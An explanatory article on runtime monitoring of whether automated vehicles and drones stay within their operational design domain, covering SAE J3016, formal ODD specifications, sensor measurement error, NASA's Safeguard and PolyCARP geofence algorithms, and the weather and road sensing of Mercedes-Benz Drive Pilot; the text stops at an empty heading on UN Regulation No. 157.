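# Runtime monitoring of whether an automated system is inside its operational domain

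## What it means to check operating conditions at run time

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions its makers designed it to work in, such as certain types of road, weather, times of day and speeds. The term comes from the car industry, but engineers now also use it for drones, aircraft, ships, trains and farm robots. These machines all have limits because their sensors have a finite range and their software can handle only the situations its developers prepared it for. Someone or something therefore has to check, while the machine is running, that it is still within those limits. The driver of an ordinary car does this mostly without thinking, but in an automated car some or all of this job falls to an ODD monitor, a part of the system that judges at run time whether the conditions hold. The monitor can be on board or remote.

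The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from an association of engineers that most people in the field call by its number, J3016. It defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". Those conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and also traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. (The wording is that of April 2021. SAE International issued a revised edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026) in September 2026.)

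One of the document's examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. The vehicle has to meet all three conditions at once, so it is outside its domain if it leaves the base, if dusk falls, or if it exceeds 25 mph.

SAE's definition of an ODD leaves a good deal open. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people about it, mostly at carmakers and their suppliers. All 13 agreed with SAE's wording but said that ODDs have no standard format. SAE's examples include "fair weather", which a monitor cannot check for until somebody decides which readings count as fair.

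### Who has to notice

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The distinction between Levels 2, 3 and 4 determines who must notice when the system leaves its domain.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises it and decides whether the conditions suit it, so a Level 2 car may have no ODD monitor. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving inside its ODD, and the person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise. The system must therefore detect that it is about to exceed its limits and issue what SAE calls a "timely request to intervene". A Level 4 system must also detect this, but it cannot rely on a person to respond, so it must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state on its own.

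These levels describe what the manufacturer intends. According to SAE International, manufacturers assign the level and nobody measures it, and the document sets no performance requirements. The level specifies whether the driver or the system is responsible for noticing an exit from the operational domain, but not how reliably they must do so. A Level 3 car whose monitor missed half the fog banks it encountered would still be a Level 3 car.

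J3016 also does not necessarily count a brief change in conditions as an "ODD exit". Suppose a Level 3 motorway feature requires clearly visible lane lines, and the car comes to a short stretch where the paint has worn off. The feature can continue by following its digital map or the vehicle ahead. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature asks the driver to take over. Whether the car has left the ODD therefore depends partly on how long the lines are missing, which the written condition does not mention.

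### The check as a formula

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, turns the idea into logic. The surroundings and the vehicle have attributes, such as road type or speed, and each attribute has a value at a given time and place. An ODD specification is a list of statements about those values, joined by "and". Shakeri's worked example is a car that may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, up to 60 km/h:

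- $S_1$: road type = motorway
- $S_2$: pedestrian present = false
- $S_3$: speed < 60 km/h
- $\mathrm{Spec} = S_1 \wedge S_2 \wedge S_3$

To monitor the ODD is to evaluate this formula for the present moment and the present place. Write $c$ for the current conditions, for example (motorway, false, 52 km/h). Then

$$c \in \mathrm{ODD} \iff \mathrm{Spec}(c) = \text{true}.$$

Translating the condition into a formula is useful even in this simple example. The plain-English version lets the car go up to 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60, so the two disagree at exactly 60. A human reader would ignore the difference, but a program has to classify 60 km/h as either allowed or not allowed.

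The formula also requires a rule for attributes that the list leaves out. Shakeri describes a "permissive" convention, under which the system accepts every value of an unlisted attribute. Many cars have no smoke detector, and their specification may not mention smoke either. If that specification is permissive, a car driving through smoke from a burning field is inside its ODD, and even a flawless monitor would report it as inside. No monitor can correct this, because the defect is in the list. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) makes the general point that an ODD is necessarily an approximation of the real conditions.

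Then there is measurement. Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking the conditions "measured by an AV's sensors", and most of the practical difficulty sits in the word "measured". The monitor never has $c$. It has a measured version, call it $\hat{c}$, and it computes $\mathrm{Spec}(\hat{c})$ where everyone would like to know $\mathrm{Spec}(c)$. The two can disagree in two ways:

- A **missed exit**: $\mathrm{Spec}(c)$ is false but $\mathrm{Spec}(\hat{c})$ is true. The car is doing 61 km/h and the monitor has a reading of 59.
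- A **false alarm**: $\mathrm{Spec}(c)$ is true but $\mathrm{Spec}(\hat{c})$ is false. The car is doing 59 and the monitor has a reading of 61.

Many measurement errors do not change the monitor's verdict on whether the system is inside its domain. If a car is travelling at 40 and the speed reading is 45, the verdict is still correct unless the domain's speed limit lies between those values. Errors matter near a boundary, and for yes-or-no attributes such as whether a pedestrian is present, where any error flips the answer. Near a boundary, a noisy reading can also make the verdict switch back and forth. Designers prevent this with hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for re-entering the domain than for leaving it.

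A designer who fears missing exits from the operational domain can set the alarm at 55 km/h instead of 60, but the alarm will then also go off when the car is legitimately doing 57. False alarms can be dangerous too, since each one may end with a surprised driver taking the wheel or a car stopping where nobody expects it. Each added condition creates another opportunity for a false alarm, because the formula joins the conditions with "and", and wrongly reading one as violated is enough to trigger the alarm. Shakeri leaves the treatment of measurement error as an open problem.

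### Where the readings come from

A value can reach the monitor by roughly four routes, and the likely size of the gap between $c$ and $\hat{c}$ depends a lot on which one it takes.

Sensors can **directly measure** some conditions, such as position, speed and temperature. To check the 25 mph limit on the military base, the vehicle can count wheel rotations and compute its speed. The error is usually small and engineers know its size, but it grows when the wheels slip on ice. A subtler failure is an accurate measurement of the wrong thing. For example, a thermometer can correctly register air at 3 °C while the surface of the bridge ahead is frozen. Air temperature is then a proxy condition, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Clock time can be a similarly poor proxy for darkness. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from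 Data* gives an example in which a scenario of driving at night becomes a range of clock times that begins at 6 p.m. In Stockholm in June, a vehicle using that range would treat 6 p.m. as night even though hours of daylight remained and its clock was accurate.

The monitor **looks up** other conditions, such as whether the vehicle is on a motorway or in an area where it has a permit, because no sensor measures them directly. It takes the vehicle's position and reads the answer from a map, which may include a geofence, a boundary that the vehicle must not cross. Errors in either the position or the map can make the answer wrong. A service road often runs alongside a motorway, perhaps fifteen metres away, and a position error of that size can place the vehicle on the wrong road. Even if the position is perfect, a year-old map may be out of date.

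The system has to **infer from perception** whether there is fog, roadworks or floodwater. For fog, software might look for low contrast in the camera image, but dirt on the lens also lowers contrast. For floodwater, it has to recognise the water and then estimate its depth, which is harder because three centimetres and forty centimetres can look much the same from above. A monitor that infers conditions this way tends to use the same cameras and lidars as the driving function, so one event such as glare can disable both (a common-cause failure).

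Finally, the vehicle **receives some information from outside**, such as weather forecasts and road closure notices. This information is useful mainly because it can cover places the vehicle's own sensors have not reached yet. But a rain forecast is still only a proxy for flooding, since it covers a whole district and a flood may cover only one lane. Closure notices can arrive late or not at all. In an example from SAE's document, a Level 4 vehicle comes upon an unannounced construction site inside its ODD and has to ask a remote human for a way around it. An hour without a closure notice may mean that every road is open or that the data link is down, and a monitor cannot tell which unless it checks the link separately.

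Information about the same condition can come from more than one source. Roadworks may be marked on the map, announced in a notice and visible to the camera, so the designer has to decide what the monitor should do when these sources disagree. If any one source can trigger an exit from the operational domain, false alarms from all of them add up, whereas if all must agree, one outdated map can make the monitor miss an exit.

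### Conditions, familiarity and correctness

An ODD monitor checks whether the listed conditions hold. People often confuse this with checking whether the inputs resemble the system's training data or whether the system is currently performing correctly.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks operating conditions, usually with fixed rules. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks a neural network's internal values or output for signs that the network is getting the current input wrong.

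The test case is a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. It also requires the aircraft to be inside an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on descent angle and attitude. The team had position and attitude data for the ODD monitor but no weather data, so the monitor checks only the cone.

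Now add artificial fog to the images and leave the aircraft where it was.

- *Do the listed conditions hold?* No, since the ODD excludes fog. The ODD monitor accepts the image anyway because the aircraft is in the cone. That is a missed exit, and the cause is a missing reading, not a wrong one.
- *Does the image resemble the training data?* Mostly not. The out-of-distribution monitor compares simple properties such as brightness and the amount of edges with those of the training images, and it rejected about 95% of the images with the heaviest fog.
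- *Is the network right?* Usually, yes. Even in the heaviest fog it located the runway correctly in about 70% of the images.

For many foggy images, the position check passes and the familiarity check fails, but the network still gets the runway right. For about one in eight of the ordinary test images, which had no added fog, both checks passed but the network made an error.

Training data don't automatically match the ODD, even though developers are supposed to collect data that represent it. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in their dataset, only about 64% lay inside the approach cone, and they had to discard the rest. If a network had been trained on the full set, many views from outside its ODD would have resembled its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the opposite mismatch, in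 which the learned model does not adequately cover some regions of the ODD. A vehicle in such a region meets every listed condition, but there are no good grounds for trusting it there.

One response is to train a second network to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes such learned detectors from its method because they have their own training data and need their own assurance, and so would require another ODD. That objection seems right, but a rule that checks whether a position lies inside a cone cannot detect fog. A designer who refuses every learned component may therefore have no check on conditions that only perception can detect.

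### Warning time

When a monitor detects that the system has left its operational domain, the system hands control to a human or stops safely. Both take time, so the warning time matters. This is the time between the monitor's alert and the moment when the system can no longer cope.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, and its driver might need ten seconds to put down a phone, look up and take over. The end of the motorway is on the map, so the monitor can raise the alert two kilometres ahead, which gives the driver 72 seconds, ample time to take over. If the camera can make out a fog bank only from 150 metres, the driver has a little over five seconds before the car reaches it, and the car will be almost 130 metres into the fog before the driver has control. If the monitor detects the fog only once the car is inside it, the car will travel nearly 280 metres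 through the fog before the driver has control. In that case the monitor correctly reports that the car is outside its ODD, but the alert may come too late to be useful.

How much a late alert matters depends on how the system performs just outside the boundary. A late alert is tolerable if the system drives somewhat worse in fog but stays safe for half a minute. If the camera becomes unusable immediately, there is no warning time. Most of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to explicitly describe the region outside the ODD where performance is degraded but still safe. Without that description, nobody can say how much warning time an alert at the boundary provides.

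J3016 is not entirely consistent about whether a Level 3 system acts before it leaves its operational design domain (ODD) or when it leaves. In the standard's table of roles, the system determines whether it is about to exceed its limits. In a note elsewhere, the system issues its request "in the event that the ADS exits its ODD" (ADS being the automated driving system), though still early enough for the person to respond. An alert at the moment of exit is early enough only if there is a margin beyond the boundary.

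To warn before the vehicle leaves its operational domain, a monitor has to evaluate the specification for a place and time the vehicle has not reached. Shakeri's notation allows this because it has one quantity for the current conditions and a more general one for the conditions at any time and location, including future ones. A predictive monitor would compute $\mathrm{Spec}$ for the point on the route where the vehicle will be in, for example, thirty seconds. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring approaches that identify approaching limits and scale back what the vehicle does before normal operation becomes unsafe.

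The end of a motorway is easy to predict because its location is fixed. Predicting the weather is guesswork, and it becomes less accurate the further ahead the system looks. Earlier alerts will therefore more often warn of fog that clears before the car arrives.

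## Geofence monitors for drones: NASA's Safeguard and PolyCARP

Position is about the easiest operating condition to monitor. A satellite receiver measures it several times a second and the limit is a line on a map, so the monitor only has to check which side of the line the drone is on. Many commercial drones have a geofence that does this, usually as part of the autopilot. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, point out that such a geofence relies on the same hardware and software as the rest of the flight control. A fault that sends the drone off course can therefore also disable the geofence.

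NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a separate on-board device, to remove that dependence. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes it as a "simplex architecture", in which a small program that engineers can verify thoroughly restrains a complex one that would be costly to certify. Before take-off the operator loads the fences as polygons, with one region to stay inside and possibly many to stay out of. The operator also loads figures for how the drone moves and, optionally, a flight plan. During the flight Safeguard needs only the drone's position, which the prototype took from GPS and from Locata, a network of small ground transmitters that works independently of GPS.

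Safeguard sets three boundaries for each region:

- The **hard boundary** is the actual limit.
- The **terminate boundary** lies a distance $\varepsilon$ before it, where $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the drone could travel after an emergency cut-off.
- The **warning boundary** lies further back, at $\rho\varepsilon$, where the operator chooses a factor $\rho$ greater than 1.

Because $\varepsilon$ depends on speed, the last two boundaries move during the flight. Safeguard has a separate output for each. The warning output normally goes to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone around. The terminate output bypasses the autopilot and goes to a mechanism that cuts the motors or releases a parachute.

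In one series of test flights, the team connected Safeguard to nothing else and repeatedly flew a drone across the edge of a rectangular region. Young and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed detections. They don't give the number of crossings, so an error rate can't be calculated, and they mention no independent measurement of the drone's actual position. The result is good evidence that Safeguard's logic works, but weaker evidence that the positions fed into it were accurate.

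In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 m/s towards a forbidden intersection. After the warning, the autopilot backed away and tried again, three times in all. The later approaches were slower, so the drone got closer to the intersection before the warning came. The team then simulated an autopilot that ignored every command, including the warning. Safeguard triggered its terminate output, which the team had set to land the drone rather than drop it, and the drone stayed out of the forbidden area.

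### Deciding whether a point is inside a polygon

A program uses the coordinates of a drone and of the geofence's corners to calculate whether the drone is inside the fence. NASA's *PolyCARP* is an open-source package of algorithms for this and related calculations, including the two standard methods.

**Ray casting** draws a ray from the drone out to infinity and counts how many edges of the fence it crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. For example, if the fence is a square with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0), (100, 100) and (0, 100), in metres, and the drone is at (30, 40), a ray going straight up crosses only the top edge, so the drone is inside. From (130, 40), the ray crosses zero edges, so the drone is outside. The method also works for complicated shapes, because each crossing takes the ray from inside to outside or back again, and its far end is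 always outside.

Counting the edges a ray crosses can give the wrong answer when the ray passes through a corner. Suppose the fence is a diamond and the drone is inside it, directly below the top corner. The upward ray leaves the diamond once but touches two edges, and a program that counts both will place the drone outside.

The **winding number** method measures how often the fence goes around the drone. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, set out PolyCARP's version:

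1. Shift all coordinates so that the drone is at the origin.
2. Find which quadrant each corner of the fence is in, numbering the quadrants 1 to 4 counterclockwise.
3. Give each edge a score. An edge that stays in one quadrant scores 0. An edge into the neighbouring quadrant scores +1 if it runs counterclockwise and −1 if it runs clockwise. An edge into the opposite quadrant scores +2 or −2, and a further calculation decides the sign.
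4. Add up the scores. If the total is zero the drone is outside, and otherwise it is inside.

For the drone at (30, 40), the corners of the square fall in quadrants 3, 4, 1 and 2. Each edge scores +1, so the total is 4 and the drone is inside. For the drone at (130, 40), the corners fall in quadrants 3, 3, 2 and 2. The edges score 0, −1, 0 and +1, so the total is 0 and the drone is outside.

Computers store most numbers with a tiny rounding error, which can change a decision here. If the computer rounds a corner's coordinate from slightly below zero to zero, the corner moves to another quadrant. Moscato and colleagues found a point about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ units outside a fence for which exact arithmetic gives a total of 0 and computer arithmetic gives 4. That error is harmless because no receiver can locate a drone anywhere near that precisely.

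An error far from the fence would be more worrying. An edge's score can be wrong whenever the drone is almost exactly level with one of the edge's corners, however distant the edge is. The usual precaution of treating a narrow strip along the fence as uncertain does not prevent such errors. Moscato and colleagues report a conjecture that an error on one edge always cancels against an error on another, but they knew of no proof.

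In their solution, the program tests whether a coordinate is above or below zero by more than the largest possible rounding error, instead of testing whether it is at least zero. If the coordinate is within that margin of zero, the program returns a warning instead of an answer. For coordinates between −1000 and 1000, the margin is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, so warnings should be rare, but the designer still has to decide what the drone does after one.

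### What the proofs cover

NASA's researchers checked these algorithms with the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) lists several of the theorems. One states that the ray-casting function reports a crossing if and only if the ray meets the edge. Another states that when a drone has strayed outside the fence, the point PolyCARP suggests for getting back is inside the fence.

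The algorithms need the fence's shape to meet certain conditions. PolyCARP checks that the corners are in counterclockwise order, that no corner is very sharp, and that non-adjacent edges are at least a minimum distance apart.

These theorems are about algorithms written in the language of PVS, but a drone runs ordinary code. The team translated the algorithms into Java, C++ and Python by hand, then compared the results with those from PVS on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. The comparison exposed four bugs, including a Java loop that stopped one edge too early. When the skipped edge was the nearest one, the program returned a recovery point almost 700 metres away instead of the correct one 2 metres away. After the fixes, all the results agreed. Narkawicz and colleagues acknowledge that such testing does not guarantee correct code.

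Moscato and colleagues automatically generated C code for the winding number method and proved that whenever the code returns "inside" or "outside", exact arithmetic would give the same result. They assume that the fence does not cross itself. They also rely on a proof that the method agrees with another algorithm. They did not attempt the harder proof that it matches a geometric definition of "inside".

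That gap is unlikely to matter in practice. The assumptions about the outside world matter much more: that the drone is at the position its receiver reports, that the polygon matches the real restricted area, and that the drone can stop within the distance calculated from its settings. The proof shows that the program computes $\mathrm{Spec}(\hat{c})$ correctly, but not that the measured position $\hat{c}$ is close to the true position $c$.

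### How far before the fence the alarm must come

Suppose the drone responds to an alarm by braking. Let $e$ be the largest position error, $t$ the delay before braking starts, $v$ the speed and $a$ the deceleration. The alarm must come at a distance of at least

$$d = e + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m during a 0.5 s delay and another 37.5 m while braking to a stop at 3 m/s². Adding a position error of 5 m gives a total of 50 m.

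Most of the 50 m is braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the alarm need not sound until about 18 m before the fence, whereas a perfect receiver at full speed would save only 5 m. The 50 m also allows no time for a human decision. If a remote pilot had to respond and took five seconds, the drone would travel 75 m during the delay and the total would be 117.5 m.

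If the permitted area is a 200 m square, a 50 m buffer along every side leaves only a 100 m square in the middle, a quarter of the area, where the drone can fly at full speed in any direction without setting off the alarm.

Safeguard's terminate boundary has to leave room for the drone to fall rather than brake. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights in preparation for a drone competition. Safeguard actually cut the power to the motors in two of them.

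The first cut-off did not go to plan. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, went into an emergency landing and drifted downwind towards the fence. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first. The drone fell from 39 m and travelled about 18 m sideways, roughly 6 m further than predicted without air resistance or wind. It still came down inside the fence, although the team had allowed too little for the extra distance. In the second cut-off, the drone fell from 28.5 m and travelled about 15 m sideways, about 3 m further than predicted in the same way.

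The team estimated from these two falls that wind carries a drone falling from 30 m about 0.57 m further for each knot of wind speed. For the competition's limit of 15 knots, they calculated a total of 21 m, including a little over 12 m for the fall itself. Two falls are weak evidence for this figure. A separate simulation gave similar distances, but the team had adjusted it to match the same two falls.

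### When the measured position is wrong

Buildings can block or reflect satellite signals. A reflected signal takes a longer path to the receiver and shifts the calculated position, an error known as multipath. The calculated position can also drift slowly while the drone hovers. Young and colleagues concluded that multipath, weak signals and jamming make the satellite receivers and cheap motion sensors on most small drones too unreliable for safety-critical use.

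Antenna placement on the drone can greatly affect the position error. Geuther and colleagues first mounted Safeguard's GPS antennas on a lower tray, then moved them to the top of the drone, where they had a clear view of the sky. They report that this reduced the position error by "approximately 500%". An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that it had been five or six times as large. If the 5 m in the calculation above came from a well-placed antenna, an error five times as large would add 20 m to the buffer.

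A drone can also monitor its satellite reception. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe 115 flights between 2021 and 2023 in which Safeguard was one of several monitors on board. A separate monitor compared the number of satellites and the estimated position uncertainty with fixed thresholds. It issued a warning at 8 satellites or 5 m of uncertainty, and recommended landing immediately at 6 satellites or 10 m. The drone could therefore keep flying with an uncertainty between 5 and 10 m, and a fence alarm that allowed for only 5 m of error could come up to 5 m too late. The uncertainty estimate came from the arrangement of the satellites in the sky, so it would not reveal a reflected signal.

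Deliberate interference can cause false alarms or missed boundary crossings. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals. The version of Safeguard that Geuther and colleagues tested used two GPS sources and ended the flight if either failed or if they disagreed too much. If somebody jams a drone in the middle of its permitted area, Safeguard will bring it down there, a false alarm that could be dangerous. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones that give a plausible but wrong position. Two GPS receivers on the same drone may both accept the false signals and agree with each other, so the drone could cross the fence without an alarm. The ground transmitters in the earlier prototype would have protected better against spoofing, since someone imitating GPS does not automatically imitate them too.

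### What a map cannot tell

Young and colleagues consider the fence polygons the part of the preloaded data most vulnerable to error. They process these data under commercial aviation standards for qualities including accuracy, completeness and timeliness. This protects the coordinates from corruption on their way to the drone. But the operator loads the fences before take-off, so they will not include a restriction imposed during the flight, such as one over a new wildfire. The drone can then enter the closed area while its monitor correctly reports that it is inside the loaded fence.

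Other aircraft aren't on the map either, and this matters more when a drone flies out of its operator's sight. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights of this kind. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. The FAA asked for further comments on that provision in January 2026, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. According to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), the final rule was due by 7 December 2026 and was still under government review on 3 December.

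Some driver assistance systems in cars also use map-based fences. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both Level 2 systems, allow hands-free driving only on roads that the manufacturer has approved and mapped, mainly divided highways. The fence is much narrower than a drone's, so a smaller position error can produce a wrong verdict. But the car doesn't have to stop before the mapped road ends, because it can hand over to a driver who should already be paying attention.

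The map doesn't show whether a vehicle has stopped in the lane or fog has formed since the morning. Operators can change the map when they learn of a hazard, as Waymo has done to keep its robotaxis away from floods, but someone or something has to detect the hazard first.

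## Rain, darkness and road type on the motorway: Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157

In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may be watching a film, so the car itself has to detect fog that the map doesn't show. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system for motorways, first offered on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It drives at up to 95 km/h in Germany. Mercedes-Benz told Carscoops that the limit in the United States remained 60 km/h.

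In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot. According to WardsAuto, American buyers of the refreshed S-Class get an advanced Level 2 system instead, which the driver must supervise, while Mercedes-Benz works on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* lists rising costs, supplier changes and limited usability as the reasons. Usability was limited largely because the operational domain covered only a narrow set of conditions.

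### The published conditions

Mercedes-Benz set out those conditions in the safety report *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), parts of which date from 2019, before the system went on sale. The table matches each condition to the sensor or data the car uses to check it.

| Condition | How the car checks it | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway with at least two lanes each way and no intersections, on an approved route | Satellite position and roadside landmarks, compared with a high-definition map | The largest acceptable position error |
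| No tunnels, toll booths or traffic lights | The map | How old the map may be |
| Lane markings that the car can detect | Sensors, with the map filling short gaps | How long a gap may last |
| Medium to dense traffic | Sensors that track other vehicles | How much traffic counts as medium |
| No heavy rain, snowstorm or heavy fog | Dedicated sensors, and a watch on how well the other sensors are performing | Every threshold |
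| No adverse construction site | Map notices and sensors | Which sites count as adverse |
| No icy road | Not stated | The method, and any temperature limit |
| Sufficient light | Not stated | The light level or the hours |

The American version worked only in daylight. The safety report lists lighting among the conditions that can limit an operational domain and describes driving "at any time of day or night" as a future goal.

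Mercedes-Benz gives the most detail on how the car checks that it is on a permitted road. The map stores the permitted routes as a geofence, and the car locates itself by two independent methods: satellite positioning with live corrections, and a comparison of the signs, poles and guardrails stored in the map with those its sensors detect. This pairing is better than two GPS receivers on one drone, because a reflected or forged satellite signal can mislead both receivers but does not affect the landmark comparison. However, the landmark method needs working sensors, and heavy snow could hide the landmarks while also making the weather unsuitable.

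The map can also include legal limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for highways in named parts of the state. The department requires manufacturers to identify the operational domain and describe common conditions in which the vehicle could not operate.

The weather conditions are much vaguer. "Heavy rain" is as open to interpretation as SAE's "fair weather". Mercedes-Benz must have chosen a threshold, but its description of the domain doesn't include it. The description also gives no rates for false alarms or for failures to detect that the car has left the domain.

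The domain's boundary can change after a customer buys the car. In June 2025 Mercedes-Benz's American sales arm, MBUSA (2025), announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available more often, including in certain construction zones. An outsider can't tell from this whether the company had enlarged the domain or corrected a monitor that was raising false alarms inside it.

### Measuring water

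Drive Pilot has a sensor in the wheel arch that Mercedes-Benz says detects wetness on the road, but the company does not describe how it works. One known method, used in the Wet Mode that Porsche introduced on its 911 in 2018, is to use a microphone to pick up the sound of water thrown by the tyres against the inside of the arch. Loose grit can make a similar noise. If Drive Pilot's sensor depends on spray, it could have almost nothing to measure in a traffic jam, even on a soaked motorway, because a tyre throws up little water at walking pace.

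Many cars detect rain with an optical sensor behind the windscreen, mainly to control the wipers. A small lamp sends infrared light into the glass at an angle, commonly about 45 degrees, and a detector measures how much comes back. Whether the light comes back depends on what touches the outside of the glass. Light passing from a material with refractive index $n_1$ towards one with a lower index $n_2$ reflects completely if its angle exceeds

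$$\theta_c = \arcsin\frac{n_2}{n_1}.$$

The critical angle for glass ($n_1 = 1.5$) against air ($n_2 = 1$) is about 42 degrees, so light at 45 degrees reflects completely. Against water ($n_2 = 1.33$) it is about 62 degrees, so much of the light escapes wherever a drop sits on the glass, and more drops weaken the signal.

The rain sensor measures the water on a few square centimetres of glass. Spray from a lorry registers as rain, and a smear left by the wiper can too. In the same rainfall, more drops hit the glass when the car is driving faster. These errors hardly matter for wipers, because the worst result is an unnecessary wipe, but they matter more if the reading ends a Level 3 drive.

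Rain and a wet road are also different conditions. After a shower, the windscreen sensor soon gives a dry reading while the road stays wet for an hour. At the start of a shower, drops can land on the glass before there is enough water on the road to make spray. A monitor with both a rain sensor and a road wetness sensor can distinguish these cases, but neither sensor can measure grip or detect a wet stretch half a kilometre ahead.

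### Measuring fog and light

Fog scatters light, which reduces the contrast between an object and its background. If an object has contrast $C_0$ seen from close up, then at distance $d$ its contrast is

$$C = C_0 e^{-\beta d},$$

where $\beta$ describes how thick the fog is. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which gives $V \approx 3/\beta$. Fog with a visibility of 100 m therefore has $\beta = 0.03$ per metre.

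A camera can estimate visibility by rearranging this formula if the software knows how far away an object is and what its contrast would be in clear air. The distance can come from the map or the lidar. The clear-air contrast is harder to determine, since a fresh white line on dark asphalt stands out more than a worn one on pale concrete. If the software looks at a line 50 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m, it will calculate a visibility of about 68 m if it assumes twice the line's true clear-air contrast, or about 186 m if it assumes half. If the domain required at least 150 m of visibility, the second error would lead the software to conclude that the car was still inside the domain when it was not.

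Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, loses more light in fog because the light has to travel out and back, so the share that survives is $e^{-2\beta d}$. In the same fog, that is 5% for an object 50 m away and only about 0.25% at 100 m. The droplets also reflect some light directly, so the lidar picks up faint echoes from air near the car that should be empty. Software can use those echoes to recognise fog, though exhaust and tyre spray produce similar ones. A misted lens cover can also look like fog to a camera, which is one reason a car needs separate checks for dirt on its sensors.

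Ambient light is easier to measure. A photodiode behind the windscreen produces a current that grows with the brightness, which falls from thousands of lux under an overcast daytime sky to perhaps ten or twenty on a lit street at night. A reading that is 20% wrong will rarely confuse the two. A more likely problem is an accurate reading that misrepresents the driving conditions. Driving under a wide bridge can look like nightfall for a second or two, so the software has to wait before it reacts. A low sun correctly produces a high reading, but that reading doesn't show whether the camera is looking straight into the sun.

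Software can also calculate the sun's height from the date, time and position, usually to within a fraction of a degree. This keeps the system from treating 6 p.m. in Stockholm in June as night. The calculation doesn't account for darkness under a thundercloud, so it and the photodiode complement each other.

### Measuring the road

The car looks up the road type in its map. A camera can roughly cross-check this by looking for motorway signs, a central barrier and a lack of oncoming traffic, but a temporary layout at roadworks can have oncoming traffic and no signs or barrier while the road is still legally a motorway.

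The car can measure the shape of the road in several ways. If it turns at a rate $\omega$ while driving at speed $v$, the radius of its path is $R = v/\omega$, or about 500 m at 95 km/h and three degrees per second. This only describes the bend the car is already in, so it needs the camera or the map to measure the bend ahead.

A camera estimates a bend from how far the lane line moves sideways. At distance $d$ the shift is approximately

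$$s = \frac{d^2}{2R}.$$

On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the lane line has shifted 1.25 m sideways at 50 m ahead. A camera that can locate the line to within 10 cm will then estimate a radius between about 930 and 1,090 m. At 20 m ahead, the line has shifted only 20 cm, and the estimate could be anywhere from 670 to 2,000 m. Fog that shortens the visible part of the line from 50 m to 20 m therefore makes the camera's estimate of the radius unreliable, even though the camera can still detect the lane.

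Fog does not affect the map, which covers the next several kilometres. Mercedes-Benz says the map gives Drive Pilot information including road geometry, route profile, traffic signs, accidents and roadworks, with updates over a data link. But the map shows the road as it was when last surveyed. The map and the sensors are most useful together when they disagree. A detected lane line that bends away from the mapped lane suggests roadworks, a position error or a perception error, each of which is a reason for the car to hand control back to the driver.

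### Using the sensors' own performance

Mercedes-Benz's second method for detecting bad weather is to monitor how well the car's sensors are working. Fog is dangerous to the car because it shortens the sensors' range, so measuring that range is more direct than measuring the fog. This method also means nobody has to decide how many millimetres of rain an hour the lidar can tolerate.

The monitor depends on the perception it is checking. A sensor that detects nothing beyond 60 m may be in fog, or there may be nothing beyond 60 m. To tell the difference, the software needs an object that should be visible, such as a mapped sign, but other vehicles may hide it in dense traffic. Drive Pilot has overlapping sensors of different kinds, and Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022) describes duplicated braking, steering, power supply and parts of the sensor system.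 Duplication protects well against a broken camera but less well against fog, which weakens every camera and the lidar at the same time. Radar is much less affected, but it can't read lane markings.

### What Regulation No. 157 requires

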